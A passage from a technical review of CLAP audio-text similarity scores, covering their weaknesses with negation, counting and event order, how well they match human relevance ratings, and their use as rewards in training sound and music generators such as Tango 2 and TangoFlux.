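Prompts can also rule sounds out, as in "rain without thunder". Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, converted AudioCaps and Clotho into a test of such prompts called NegEval-Audio. For each clip, a language model extracted the sounds in the caption and suggested others that would fit the scene. An audio-language model then checked that the suggested sounds were really absent. (A human annotator agreed with it in 445 of 460 cases.)

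The retrieval half of the test adds a true statement about an absent sound to each caption, such as "with no human speech". This shouldn't make the right clip harder to find, but the share of AudioCaps queries that ranked it first fell from 34.1% to 26.1%, averaged over eight models, five of them LAION-CLAP checkpoints. On Clotho, it fell from 16.1% to 14.4%.

The other half is multiple choice, with four captions per clip, so guessing would give 25%. When the right caption described sounds in the clip, the models chose it 67% to 85% of the time on AudioCaps. When the right caption described a sound as absent, they chose it 0.2% to 1.1% of the time on AudioCaps and 1.9% to 7.1% on Clotho.

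As with CompA, results this far below chance require a consistent error. For a clip of a crying baby, the true caption "there are no adult voices" names a sound that isn't in the clip, while the false caption "there is no baby crying" names one that is. If the score doesn't reflect the word "no", it will be higher for the false caption almost every time.

Kuan and Lee also made 1,000 pairs of clips that were identical except that one contained a particular sound and the other a filler of similar loudness. Averaged over the five LAION-CLAP checkpoints, prompts that asked for the sound scored 0.072 higher on the clip that had it. Prompts that ruled the sound out should have scored lower on that clip, but they scored 0.018 higher. A generator trained with these scores on the prompt "rain, with no thunder" would therefore tend to get extra reward for adding thunder, about a quarter as much as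 if the prompt had asked for it.

Much of the problem is in the text encoder. Changing "with" to "with no" moved the text vector only 30% as far as replacing one of the sounds did. Zhang and colleagues found further evidence when they replaced each clip with an accurate written description, so that a text-embedding model only had to match text with text. The model ranked a correct description first for 65.0% of the queries about order but only 17.5% of those about negation, so better audio encoding would not fix the negation errors.

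Kuan and Lee tried a fix that needs no training. They subtracted 0.2 times the vector for the unwanted sound from the vector for the whole prompt. On the multiple-choice test, this changed the average accuracy of the CLAP-type models by −0.7 to +3.5 points. The share of correct clips in the top five rose by an average of 1.2 points on AudioCaps and 1.7 on Clotho.

For a fixed prompt, this repair ranks clips the same way as subtracting a fifth of each clip's similarity to "thunder" from its main score. A developer could therefore remove "no thunder" from the prompt, score clips against the rest, and subtract a larger penalty for thunder. This seems more promising than relying on the encoder to understand "no", but it requires software that can find the negated phrase in each prompt.

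### Number and duration

CLAP models probably have trouble with counting too, because they average audio vectors over time. Three half-second barks make up 15% of a ten-second average, and so does a single bark lasting a second and a half. Unless the vectors for individual moments contain some information about repetition, the average cannot be used to tell the two clips apart. LAION-CLAP also repeats short clips before encoding them, so the count may already be wrong by then.

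The one direct test of counting used voices. Elizalde and colleagues gave the 2022 Microsoft model recordings with up to ten speakers, along with captions of the form "3 persons speaking" for every number from 0 to 10. The right number scored highest 17.9% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. The best classifier they trained on labeled examples, using the same audio encoder, reached 77.8%. The encoder can evidently learn to count speakers, but training on captions had not connected the count to the number in the text. Some of the classifiers also retrained the encoder, so the original vectors may not have contained the count. Ten speakers are much harder to count than three barks, and the model is old, so this is weak evidence about how a current checkpoint would score "a dog barks three times".

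Similarity scores also handle duration poorly. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a sound of a particular length, OmniEmbed-7B and the language model it is built on each chose the right clip out of two less than half the time, while people chose correctly 97.5% of the time. Replacing the similarity score with that language model as a judge would therefore not help with duration.

### Three attempts at repair

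The main way to teach a model the order of sounds is to train it on hard negatives, which are wrong captions that differ from the right one only in the detail the model should learn. Yuan and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned LAION-CLAP with reordered captions to make T-CLAP. ChatGPT wrote some of these captions. Others came from 50,000 clips made by joining short recordings of single sounds, where reversing the order of the labels automatically gives a wrong caption.

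T-CLAP scored a clip's true caption above the reordered one 87.2% of the time, compared with 56.2% for LAION-CLAP. Accuracy at choosing between two clips, which is closer to what a reward has to do, rose from 53.2% to 72.0%. In ordinary retrieval on AudioCaps, T-CLAP ranked the right clip first for 39.7% of captions, up from 34.2%, though its training on 1.9 million extra captioned clips may account for that gain. On Clotho, the share of clips with a right caption in the top five fell from 51.2% to 44.9%.

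Ghosh and colleagues train CompA-CLAP in two stages. In the first, GPT-4 writes three wrong captions per clip by reordering events, replacing prepositions or swapping which source makes which sound. The second uses about 251,000 synthetic clips, each made by joining or overlaying up to four labeled snippets. Each synthetic clip has several correct captions, some describing only part of the scene, and several wrong ones.

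This raised the group score on order from 11.5% for their own CLAP model to 33.9%, and the audio score from 15.8% to 35.6%. Retrieval on AudioCaps and Clotho hardly changed, and accuracy at classifying everyday sounds fell only from 90.2% to 89.1%. The attribute group score rose only from 14.8% to 15.1%, still below chance. People score much higher on both parts, and the best judge in the AQAScore tests also scores higher, with 45.8% on order.

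*Temporal Enhancement of Contrastive Audio-Language Models* (Sinha, Migozzi and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model has to recognize that a clip contains two sounds before it can learn their order. On the paper's test, the original CLAP model identified both sounds in a joined pair only 9.6% of the time. The paper's method, TeminAL, therefore first teaches the model to distinguish single sounds from pairs, then trains it on reversed and overlapping versions of the pairs. The method updates only about 10% of the model's parameters and uses one small dataset.

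Identification of both sounds rose to 46.8%, and accuracy on their order task rose from 33.3% to 54.6%. The cost was a fall from 81.2% to 75.1% in classifying single sounds, a serious loss for a reward that also has to check event presence. (Sinha and colleagues call their model T-CLAP as well, but it is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' model.)

### Whether hard negatives teach order or wording

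A model trained on reordered captions might learn a shortcut that works only for those captions instead of learning what "followed by" means. Yuan and colleagues saw signs of this. The captions from ChatGPT often used "first" or strung events together with commas, and the model overfitted to these patterns, which is partly why they added the automatically made captions. The 87.2% figure may still be inflated, because a language model also wrote most of the wrong captions in that test, and the trained model could reject them by their style. Style can't explain the 72.0% for choosing between clips, because both clips are compared with the same caption.

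The other repairs also depend on wording. CompA-CLAP does worse on prepositions that were not in its training data. TeminAL's accuracy is 54.6% on the order task but 32.5% when the prompts have an unfamiliar form, compared with 26% for the original CLAP model. CLAP models were sensitive to wording before anyone added hard negatives. In failures that *Do Audio-Language Models Understand Linguistic Variations?* (2024) examined, CLAP tended to retrieve clips that matched the part of the query where a sound's original name was kept, even when the clip as a whole was wrong.

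There is also evidence that these models learn something more general than a task's format. CompA-CLAP scored 54.5% on Sinha and colleagues' order task, almost the same as TeminAL, although its training did not follow that task's format. When Yuan and colleagues trained the generator AudioLDM with T-CLAP as its text encoder, listeners rated the timing of events at 3.8, against 2.8 with LAION-CLAP. This tests T-CLAP as an input to a generator rather than as a reward, but such a large improvement would be unlikely if the text vectors contained no usable information about order.

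Hard negatives therefore seem to teach some real sensitivity to order, but it weakens as the wording moves away from the training captions. It is less clear how well this sensitivity extends to longer sequences, because CompA's order items contain only two main sounds. Before using one of these models as a reward, a developer could collect pairs of the generator's own clips with the same sounds in different orders, write each prompt in several ways, and count how often the right clip scores higher. A model that passes only with "followed by" might still be usable if every training prompt uses that phrase.

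## How closely similarity scores follow human ratings

Researchers design swapped captions and "no thunder" prompts to expose one weakness at a time. Many generated clips have simpler faults, such as a missing sound, and CLAP could still agree with listeners fairly well on those. Several groups have checked this by correlating CLAPScore with people's ratings of how well clips match their texts.

### The listening studies

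Most of the evidence on general sound comes from four collections of ratings:

| Collection | Clips | Ratings per clip | Scale | Generators | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELATE | 5,460 | 3 to 4 | 0 to 10 | 4 | Yes, about a third |
| PAM | 500 | 10 | 1 to 5 | 4 | Apparently |
| BATON | 2,763 | One label | Aligned or not | 1 | No |
| XACLE | 13,500 | 4 | 0 to 10 | 8 | Yes |

For RELATE, Kanamori and colleagues took 2,000 captions from AudioCaps, half of which contain a word that indicates order, such as "before" or "then". They paired each caption with its original recording and with clips from two of the four generators. Ratings were lower for longer captions and for captions with order words, and the drop was larger for generated clips than for real ones. *Human-CLAP* uses 2,405 pairs from the test half of RELATE, so it isn't a separate listening study.

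In *PAM*, Deshmukh, Alharthi and colleagues (2024) had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rate clips for 100 AudioCaps captions. They report 500 clips from four generators, but one clip per caption from each generator would give only 400, so the total must include the original recordings. The same workers rated each clip's quality and then its relevance, so noise may have lowered some clips' relevance scores.

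The BATON labels are the closest to what a reward has to predict. In *BATON*, Liao, Han and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write prompts that combine two or three common sounds, and generated five clips per prompt with one model, Tango. Annotators marked each of 2,763 clips as aligned or not aligned with its prompt, or skipped it. They accepted 56.1% of the clips for two-sound prompts and rejected 28.4%. For three-sound prompts, where the order also had to be right, they accepted 37.8% and rejected 59.4%.

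XACLE is a 2026 competition to predict human ratings of how relevant audio is to a text. According to *SPO-CLAPScore* (Takano and Yoshida, 2026), the dataset has 7,500 text-audio pairs for training, 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing. Each text in the training and validation data comes with three clips, all rated by the same listeners. The test ratings come from different listeners. The organizers ranked entries mainly by SRCC.

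### CLAPScore's correlation with the ratings

The table below gives the LCC and SRCC, in that order, between CLAPScore and average relevance ratings. Most of the figures come from the AQAScore tests by Kuan and colleagues and from *Cottage* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which also used ratings built on Clotho. None of these CLAP models were trained on human ratings.

| Measured by | CLAP model | RELATE | PAM | XACLE | Clotho |
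|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuan and colleagues | LAION, 630k-best | 0.448 / 0.432 | 0.472 / 0.477 | – | – |
| Kuan and colleagues | LAION, 630k + AudioSet | 0.442 / 0.420 | 0.384 / 0.377 | – | – |
| Kuan and colleagues | LAION, music + speech | 0.395 / 0.351 | 0.463 / 0.454 | – | – |
| Kuan and colleagues | LAION, music + AudioSet | 0.379 / 0.364 | 0.436 / 0.436 | – | – |
| Kuan and colleagues | LAION, music + speech + AudioSet | 0.369 / 0.355 | 0.435 / 0.434 | – | – |
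| Lin and colleagues | LAION | 0.437 / 0.411 | 0.493 / 0.488 | 0.472 / 0.398 | 0.396 / 0.378 |
| Kanamori and colleagues | LAION | 0.375 / 0.351 | – | – | – |
| Kanamori and colleagues | Microsoft | 0.208 / 0.181 | – | – | – |
| *Human-CLAP* | LAION | 0.294 / 0.280 | – | – | – |
| *Human-CLAP* | Microsoft | 0.296 / 0.278 | – | – | – |

CLAPScore clearly tracks relevance to some degree, but its Spearman correlation (SRCC) with human ratings ranges from 0.18 to 0.43 for RELATE alone. Depending on the study, either about 0.3 or about 0.45 is a reasonable summary of its correlation with listeners' ratings.

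### Why the figures differ

The choice of checkpoint explains part of the spread. On the same clips, the LCC of the five LAION checkpoints ranges from 0.369 to 0.448 on RELATE and from 0.384 to 0.472 on PAM. The 630k-best checkpoint has the highest LCC on both. But the checkpoint trained on the 630,000 pairs plus AudioSet comes second on RELATE and last on PAM, so a developer can't safely choose a checkpoint based on a single listening study.

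Other differences are harder to explain. The LAION model's SRCC is 0.07 higher in Kanamori and colleagues' results than in *Human-CLAP*, and the Microsoft model's is 0.10 lower. Kanamori and colleagues tested on 1,311 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 0.03, so chance is unlikely to account for all of this. The two groups probably used different checkpoints or prepared the audio differently.

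The correlation also depends on the range of quality in the sample. If almost every clip matches its text well, small errors in the score are enough to change the ranking. *Human-CLAP* shows this by splitting its test pairs. The LAION model's SRCC is 0.280 on the whole set, but 0.205 among pairs that listeners rated 5 or lower and 0.162 among pairs they rated higher. Lin and colleagues found that ratings in both RELATE and XACLE cluster near the maximum, so many comparisons are between clips that listeners thought were nearly perfect.

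The mix of real and generated audio has a similar effect. In *Human-CLAP*, the same model's SRCC is 0.201 on real recordings and 0.338 on generated clips. Most recordings match their captions well, which narrows the range of ratings, so a study that includes many of them will understate how closely CLAPScore follows human ratings of generated audio.

Within the generated clips, the SRCC between CLAPScore and human ratings is 0.288 for AudioLDM, 0.332 for AudioLDM 2, 0.178 for Tango and 0.144 for Tango 2. All four are below the 0.338 for the combined clips, so part of the combined agreement seems to come from telling weak generators from strong ones, which doesn't help someone training a single generator. CLAPScore also seems to become less informative as a generator improves, since the SRCC is lowest for Tango 2, which follows prompts better than AudioLDM 2.

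Listeners also disagree with each other. Takano and Yoshida describe an XACLE clip rated 0, 8, 9 and 10. Its average is 6.75, but would be 9 without the 0. Lin and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between clips, to measure how consistent relevance ratings are. For RELATE, it is 0.449 for one person's rating and 0.762 for a clip's average rating.

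This limits how closely any automatic score can match the ratings. If ratings are true relevance plus independent noise, a score that measured true relevance perfectly would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.762}$, or 0.87, with the average ratings. Dividing the LCC of 0.437 that Lin and colleagues report for CLAPScore on RELATE by 0.87 gives an estimated correlation of 0.50 with true relevance. Noise in the ratings therefore explains some of the gap between CLAPScore and a perfect correlation, but most of the gap comes from CLAP itself.

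It might be fairer to compare CLAPScore with a single extra listener. Under the same assumptions, two people's ratings of the same clips correlate at about 0.45, and CLAPScore correlates with one person's ratings at about 0.34, which is decent for such a cheap metric. But averaging doesn't cancel out CLAP's mistakes the way it does those of different listeners.

CLAPScore probably looks better on PAM largely because PAM has ten raters per clip. If each rater were as consistent as those in RELATE, averaging ten of them would raise the ceiling to about 0.94. That alone would raise an LCC from 0.437 to about 0.47, compared with the 0.493 that Lin and colleagues got.

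### From a correlation to the chance of picking the better clip

A correlation of 0.3 or 0.45 is hard to interpret for someone who wants to know how often a reward prefers the right clip. There is a simple conversion if scores and ratings are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and any weighted sum of them does too. Take two clips at random. The difference between their scores and the difference between their ratings then also have correlation r. After rescaling, one can picture the two differences as the positions of a random point along two axes that meet at an angle of $\arccos r$, with every direction for the point equally likely. The differences have opposite signs only when the point falls in one of two wedges, which together take up a fraction $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of the circle. The chance that the score ranks the two clips as listeners do is therefore

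$$P = 1 - \frac{\arccos r}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A linear correlation of 0.29 with human ratings, about the value in *Human-CLAP*, means that the score puts two clips in the same order as the ratings 59% of the time. At 0.47, the correlation for the best LAION checkpoint on PAM in Kuan and colleagues' tests, the figure is 66%. Even a perfect score would reach only about 84% on RELATE, because the ratings are noisy.

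Real ratings are skewed, so the assumption of normality is only approximate. Kendall's tau is a check that doesn't depend on it. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. For the same two cases, τ is 0.192 and 0.337, which gives 60% and 67%.

### Clips made from one prompt

These percentages are for pairs of clips drawn from the whole collection, usually with different prompts, but a reward has to rank clips made from the same prompt. A correlation pooled over prompts can poorly predict how well a score does this.

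To see why, split the variation in scores and ratings into differences between prompts' averages and differences among the clips for one prompt. Let $b_s$ and $b_y$ be the shares of the variance in scores and in ratings that lie between prompts. The pooled correlation is then

$$r = \sqrt{b_s b_y}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-b_s)(1-b_y)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Suppose both shares are one half. A score with $r_{\text{between}} = 0.6$ and $r_{\text{within}} = 0.2$ has a pooled correlation of 0.4, and so does a score with the two values swapped. By the conversion above, the first score would order 56% of same-prompt pairs correctly and the second would order 70% correctly. The first score mostly reflects that prompts like "rain" are easy and prompts with three events are hard, which doesn't help the generator improve.

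Kuan and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement on the BATON labels. One measure is the AUC, the chance that a clip annotators accepted scores higher than one they rejected. It appears to cover clips from all the prompts together. For the other measure, Baton-Pair, they matched an accepted and a rejected clip for the same prompt. They also made same-prompt pairs from RELATE, with clips from different generators and only where the ratings were more than two points apart. All values are percentages:

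| LAION-CLAP checkpoint | RELATE-Pair | AUC, two sounds | Baton-Pair, two sounds | AUC, three sounds | Baton-Pair, three sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 630k-best | 71.0 | 58 | 69.0 | 62 | 61.9 |
| 630k + AudioSet | 75.2 | 53 | 64.6 | 62 | 57.5 |
| Music + speech | 71.0 | 55 | 66.2 | 63 | 56.8 |
| Music + AudioSet | 76.0 | 57 | 65.8 | 56 | 60.0 |
| Music + speech + AudioSet | 69.8 | 56 | 64.7 | 54 | 58.0 |

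CLAPScore is probably more useful as a reward than its near-chance AUCs for two-sound prompts suggest, because the same-prompt results are about 10 points better. The gap is likely because CLAP gives some prompts higher scores than others regardless of the clip, perhaps because of their wording or because their sounds were common in its training data. An accepted clip for a low-scoring prompt can then score below a rejected clip for a high-scoring one. Comparing clips for one prompt removes this problem, and so does subtracting the group's mean in GRPO. The problem remains when one CLAPScore threshold is used to filter clips across many prompts.

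The pooled figure can also make a checkpoint look better than it is. On three-sound prompts, the music and speech checkpoint has the highest AUC, 63%, but the lowest accuracy on same-prompt pairs, 56.8%. Conversely, the music and AudioSet checkpoint is next to last in LCC on RELATE but the best on RELATE-Pair. Someone choosing a reward by its pooled correlation could easily pick the wrong checkpoint.

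Baton-Pair is the most relevant of these tests for training, because both clips come from the same generator and prompt. Its results, 57% to 69%, still overstate how much a developer would learn from an average pair. Excluding skipped clips, annotators accepted about two thirds of Tango's clips for two-sound prompts. At most 45% of pairs drawn for the same prompt will therefore contain one accepted and one rejected clip. In the rest, annotators gave both clips the same label, but CLAPScore will still score one higher, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the prompt. Taking the highest- and lowest-scoring of five clips, as Hung and colleagues do, probably helps because the gap in scores is wider.

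CLAPScore is also least accurate on three-sound prompts, where it picks the accepted clip only 57% to 62% of the time. Tango most needs correction on these prompts, since annotators rejected most of its clips there. The low accuracy is consistent with CLAP's weakness at distinguishing the order of sounds, though a third sound also makes it harder to check that every sound is present.

### Encoders retrained on human ratings

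One way to improve the score is to train it on the ratings themselves. *Human-CLAP* fine-tunes LAION-CLAP on just 1,925 rated pairs. In the version with the highest correlations, the loss is

$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{wSCE}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |a_i - y_i|$$

where $a_i$ is the average rating rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $y_i$ is the cosine, with negative values set to zero. $L_{\text{wSCE}}$ is CLAP's usual contrastive loss with each pair's contribution multiplied by $a_i$, so training no longer pulls a clip towards a text that listeners thought was wrong for it.

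This raised the SRCC from 0.280 to 0.457, and the share of pairs in the right order (estimated from tau) from 60% to 66%. Most of the gain came from the loss term that predicts the ratings directly, which reached 0.453 on its own, compared with 0.383 for the weighted contrastive loss alone. For all generated clips together, the SRCC rose from 0.338 to 0.583, but Tango 2's clips remained the hardest to rank, at 0.310. The test and training data used the same four generators and took prompts from the same dataset.

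Kanamori and colleagues instead trained a new predictor on RELATE. It combines the audio encoder BYOL-A with RoBERTa and processes the audio features in sequence. Its SRCC was 0.383, against 0.351 for LAION-CLAP on the same pairs. A better choice of CLAP checkpoint could remove nearly all of that advantage. The 630k-best checkpoint reached 0.432 on RELATE without any training on ratings, though on a larger set of test pairs. The predictor did much better than LAION-CLAP on clips with music (0.599 against 0.186) and slightly worse on animal sounds.

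A similar model served as the official baseline for XACLE, where it reached an SRCC of 0.335. That is lower than the 0.398 Lin and colleagues got from LAION-CLAP with no training on ratings at all. The leading entries did far better:

- *The TMU System for the XACLE Challenge* (2026) came third with 0.632. It is a small audio-language model that learned first to write captions, then to imitate CLAPScore, and finally to predict the human ratings.
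- Takano and Yoshida came sixth with 0.614. They kept the cosine but fine-tuned a newer audio encoder, M2D-CLAP, and averaged the predictions of 18 models. They also standardized each listener's ratings, so that a 7 from someone who rarely goes above 7 counts as high praise.
- *Stacking Complementary CLAP Embeddings for Improving Text-Audio Alignment Correspondence Scoring* leaves its encoders unchanged and trains only on their output. The best single encoder, from Microsoft, reached 0.552, and combining several CLAP models improved on that because they make different mistakes.

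Takano and Yoshida's LCC of 0.654 corresponds to ordering about 73% of pairs correctly. If the test listeners were as consistent as Lin and colleagues found XACLE's raters to be, the system's scores agree with a listener's ratings slightly better than another listener's would. Its SRCC is only 0.018 below the third-place entry's, which suggests that comparing two vectors isn't the main obstacle to matching this kind of rating. An audio-language model that Lin and colleagues trained as a judge does a little better still, with an SRCC of 0.652. Takano and Yoshida's result doesn't show that the cosine captures order or negation, because an overall rating depends on many other things.

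When the original CLAP hasn't learned the relevant vocabulary, training on different captions can help more than training on ratings. For *Audiobox*, Vyas, Shi and colleagues (2023) needed to score speech against descriptions such as "a young woman speaks with a high pitch and fast pace". CLAP's training captions mostly describe sound events and rarely mention accents or speaking styles. They trained Joint-CLAP on descriptions of both sounds and speech, and the LCC with listeners' judgments of described speech rose from 0.028 to 0.727. By the conversion above, the share of pairs in the right order rose from 51% to 76%. The gain is large mostly because CLAP handled this material so poorly to begin with, so one shouldn't expect a similar gain for sound effects.

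### Clips from unfamiliar generators

A predictor trained on human ratings may rely on traits of the generators in its training data. For example, if one generator often ignores prompts and also leaves a faint hiss, the predictor can do well by giving low scores to clips with hiss. Okamoto, Tonami and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigation of generalization to unseen audio generation models* that such cues are easy to pick up. A small classifier on top of the XACLE baseline's audio encoder picked the correct generator out of four for more than 92% of clips.

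They then divided XACLE's eight generators into two groups of four and trained the baseline on each group in turn. On clips from the group that includes TangoFlux, the baseline's SRCC was 0.393 after training on that group and 0.144 after training on the other. On clips from the group that includes Tango 2, the corresponding figures were 0.339 and 0.210. An SRCC of 0.144 corresponds to about 55% of pairs in the right order, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

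Okamoto and colleagues tried to remove the cues that identify the generator by training the predictor to make the generator harder to identify. Results on unfamiliar generators improved only slightly, from 0.144 to 0.161 and from 0.210 to 0.241, and in one case the classifier got better at identifying the generator. The baseline is a weak predictor, and the leading XACLE entries may well generalize better. PAM can't show whether they do, because three of its four generators come from model families that are also in XACLE.

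This is a more serious problem for a reward than for an evaluation metric, because training keeps changing the generator. After enough updates, its clips may no longer resemble any that listeners rated, even if the original ratings covered that generator. A developer could address this by collecting new ratings during training. *Human-CLAP* needed fewer than 2,000 clips, with about 8,000 ratings in total, so a developer could probably afford to do this a few times.

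## Training sound and music generators on similarity scores

Developers have trained several generators on similarity scores despite the scores' weaknesses, mostly using encoders that had not been trained on human ratings. Training on a score usually raises it, so a higher CLAPScore after training on CLAP is weak evidence that a generator follows prompts better. Listening tests are better evidence, especially when listeners rate prompt adherence separately from sound quality.

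Two automatic measures also help, as long as the training doesn't target them. To compute the Fréchet audio distance (FAD), researchers run generated clips and real recordings through a pretrained network and compare the average and spread of the two sets of outputs. The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the label probabilities that a sound classifier assigns to a generated clip and to a real recording with the same caption. Lower is better for both. KL reflects adherence to the caption more closely than FAD does, because leaving out a sound in the caption, such as a dog barking, changes the label probabilities. Both measures depend on the network used, so their values aren't comparable between studies that use different networks.

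### Tango 2 and pairs made in advance

An early example is Tango 2, a version of the generator Tango trained with DPO. Majumder, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Tango 2*, built a dataset for it called Audio-Alpaca, which has 15,025 pairs of preferred and rejected clips. They chose 14,000 varied captions from AudioCaps, plus captions containing words such as "before" or "then", and made pairs in three ways:

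- **Repeated generation (5,729 pairs).** Tango generated four clips for the same caption, in some cases with different numbers of denoising steps. The clip with the highest CLAPScore became the preferred one, and each of the others could serve as the rejected one.
- **Replaced sounds (4,544 pairs).** GPT-4 rewrote the caption so that it was partly wrong, for example by turning race cars into bicycles. Tango's clip for the rewritten caption became the rejected clip for the original caption.
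- **Changed sequences (4,752 pairs).** GPT-4 reordered the events in a caption, or added or removed one. A man speaking before a sewing machine starts might become a sewing machine followed by a man. Tango's clip for the altered caption was again the rejected one.

CLAP also filtered the pairs, keeping only those in which two LAION-CLAP checkpoints both scored the preferred clip higher than the rejected one, by at least 0.05 on the first and 0.08 on the second. The preferred clip itself had to score at least 0.45 on the first and 0.60 on the second. An upper limit on the score gap removed pairs in which the rejected clip was too bad to be a useful contrast.

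This filter probably removed many of the pairs that could have taught the model to put sounds in the right order. LAION-CLAP barely distinguishes two clips with the same sounds in opposite orders, so their scores would rarely differ by the required amount. The remaining pairs are more likely to differ in some other way, such as a missing sound. Tango also had an ordering error rate of 88% on a separate test of timing, so many of the preferred clips presumably had the wrong order too.

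Majumder and colleagues trained Tango for one pass on the preferred clips alone and four passes of DPO, which took about 3.5 hours on two graphics cards. The results were:

| Measure | Tango | Tango 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CLAPScore | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| FAD | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| KL | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Ordering error rate | 88.2% | 87% |
| Listeners' relevance (1 to 5) | 3.77 | 4.07 |
| Listeners' quality (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.99 |

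The relevance ratings suggest a real improvement in adherence to prompts, though they cover only 50 prompts. Very little of the improvement seems to come from better ordering. The error rate barely changed, and relevance rose about as much on prompts with a time sequence (3.67 to 3.99) as on other prompts (3.88 to 4.16).

CLAPScore and listeners' relevance ratings also rose most on different kinds of prompts. CLAPScore rose by 0.03 on prompts with several events and by 0.01 on prompts with one, whereas listeners' ratings rose by 0.27 on prompts with several events and by 0.61 on prompts with one. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the averages imply that only about five of the 50 prompts had a single event.

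The rewritten captions seem to have mattered more than CLAP's ranking. CLAPScore stayed at 0.54 when Majumder and colleagues trained only on pairs from repeated generation, but rose to 0.56 when they trained only on pairs from rewritten captions. The second set is larger, which may explain part of the difference. But rewriting the caption also gives a reason to expect the rejected clip to be wrong, whereas with repeated generation the only evidence that it is wrong is CLAP's score.

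### TangoFlux and fresh pairs in every round

Ranking clips by CLAPScore can work without rewritten captions, at least with more pairs and repeated training. Hung and colleagues trained TangoFlux this way, using a method they call CLAP-ranked preference optimization (CRPO). In each round, they draw a new random set of captions from the 45,000 in the AudioCaps training set, pair the current generator's highest- and lowest-scoring clips for each caption, and train the generator on these pairs for eight passes. The updated generator then makes the clips for the next round.

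Five clips per prompt seems reasonable. After one round, CLAPScore was 0.443 with two clips per prompt, 0.453 with five and 0.455 with ten, though FAD improved from 79.1 with five to 77 with ten.

CRPO benefits from generating new pairs each round. Hung and colleagues compared it with a version that reused the pairs from the first round. With the reused pairs, CLAPScore peaked in the second round and then fell below its first-round value, while KL got worse. With new pairs, CLAPScore rose until the fourth round and KL tended to improve. New pairs contain the generator's current mistakes rather than ones it may have already stopped making.

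Hung and colleagues suggest that overoptimization caused the decline with fixed pairs. Overfitting to the old pairs seems a better explanation, because an overoptimized generator would normally keep getting higher scores on new prompts. This is uncertain, though, because Hung and colleagues measured CLAPScore with a different checkpoint from the one that ranked the clips.

They also tested CRPO against older preference data by training the same starting model on each dataset. Listeners rated the results on 50 AudioCaps test prompts, and the ratings below are standardized:

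| Preference data | CLAPScore | FAD | KL | Relevance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.431 | 80.2 | 1.22 | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| BATON | 0.437 | 80.5 | 1.20 | −0.04 | −0.21 |
| Audio-Alpaca | 0.448 | 80.0 | 1.20 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| CRPO, one round | 0.453 | 79.1 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| CRPO, five rounds | 0.480 | 75.1 | 1.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

This is the best evidence here that training a sound generator on CLAP's ranking can improve adherence, because the generators compared differ only in preference data and number of rounds. FAD and KL also improved, so the gains were not confined to the optimized score. The better-known comparison with Tango 2 and Stable Audio Open involves generators with different designs and training data.

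However, the gains in relevance shrank faster than the gains in CLAPScore. The first of the five rounds produced 72% of the total improvement in relevance but 45% of the improvement in CLAPScore. These shares are rough because there were 50 prompts, but a developer who watched only CLAPScore would probably overestimate the value of the later rounds.

CLAPScore also barely reflects the improvement from training on human labels. Training on BATON's labels raised relevance by 0.17 but CLAPScore by only 0.006. Training on Audio-Alpaca raised relevance by slightly more, 0.21, and CLAPScore by 0.017. The larger gain in CLAPScore is unsurprising because the pairs in Audio-Alpaca were selected using CLAP.

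CRPO's advantage over BATON and Audio-Alpaca doesn't show that CLAP's rankings are better than human labels. BATON is much smaller, and the clips in both datasets come from Tango, while CRPO trains TangoFlux on its own clips. A fairer test would have people label the same number of pairs of TangoFlux's clips.

### GRPO with CLAP, KL and FAD rewards

Hung and colleagues also tried a GRPO loss on a fixed set of clips. It did slightly worse than one round of CRPO, with a CLAPScore of 0.448 and a KL of 1.26. This is a weak test of GRPO, which normally scores new clips as the generator changes.

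Gu and colleagues gave GRPO a larger role. They also started from TangoFlux, but fine-tuned it on an internal audio dataset with detailed captions written by a language model. They then ran GRPO with CLAPScore, KL and FAD as rewards, separately and together. CLAPScore needs only a prompt and a clip, while the other two require real recordings for comparison. FAD measures a set of clips, and the paper doesn't explain how it becomes a reward for a single clip.

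The new captions accounted for about 91% of the total gain in CLAPScore, raising it from 0.326 to 0.546 before any reinforcement learning. GRPO with all three rewards then raised it to 0.567. Most of the drop in KL also came from the new captions, which lowered it from 2.14 to 1.03. GRPO then lowered it to 1.01.

The results for each reward, starting from the model with the new captions, were:

| Reward | FAD | KL | CLAPScore |
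|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161.9 | 1.028 | 0.546 |
| CLAP | 171.8 | 1.060 | 0.565 |
| FAD | 157.7 | 1.090 | 0.553 |
| KL | 167.5 | 1.021 | 0.559 |
| All three | 158.8 | 1.012 | 0.567 |

Training on CLAP alone improved CLAPScore and worsened both of the other measures. The harm is better established than the benefit. The paper gives a margin of about ±0.03 for each CLAPScore, which is larger than any difference in that column. The margins for KL are only about ±0.01, and the increase with the CLAP reward was 0.03. (The paper doesn't say what the margins represent, and a comparison prompt by prompt might be more precise.)

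The FAD reward gave the best FAD but the worst KL, and the KL reward made FAD worse. Combining the CLAP, FAD and KL rewards improved every score in the table, without lowering CLAPScore compared with the CLAP reward alone. But the combined reward includes every metric in the table, so none of them is an independent check, and Gu and colleagues did not run a listening test. Their results show that GRPO can improve several automatic scores at once, but not whether listeners would hear a closer match to the prompt.

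### MusicRL and the MuLan reward

Google's MusicRL fine-tunes the music generator MusicLM with reinforcement learning. MusicLM generates a piece as a sequence of audio tokens, so it directly gives the probability of each token. Cideron and colleagues used REINFORCE, which makes a sequence more likely when its reward is higher than expected. A second network estimates the expected reward, and a penalty limits how far the generator drifts from MusicLM.

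The training needs prompts but no recordings. A language model wrote most of the prompts, about 4 million sentences describing 150,000 popular songs. The rest came from music captions, short tags and MusicLM users' prompts.

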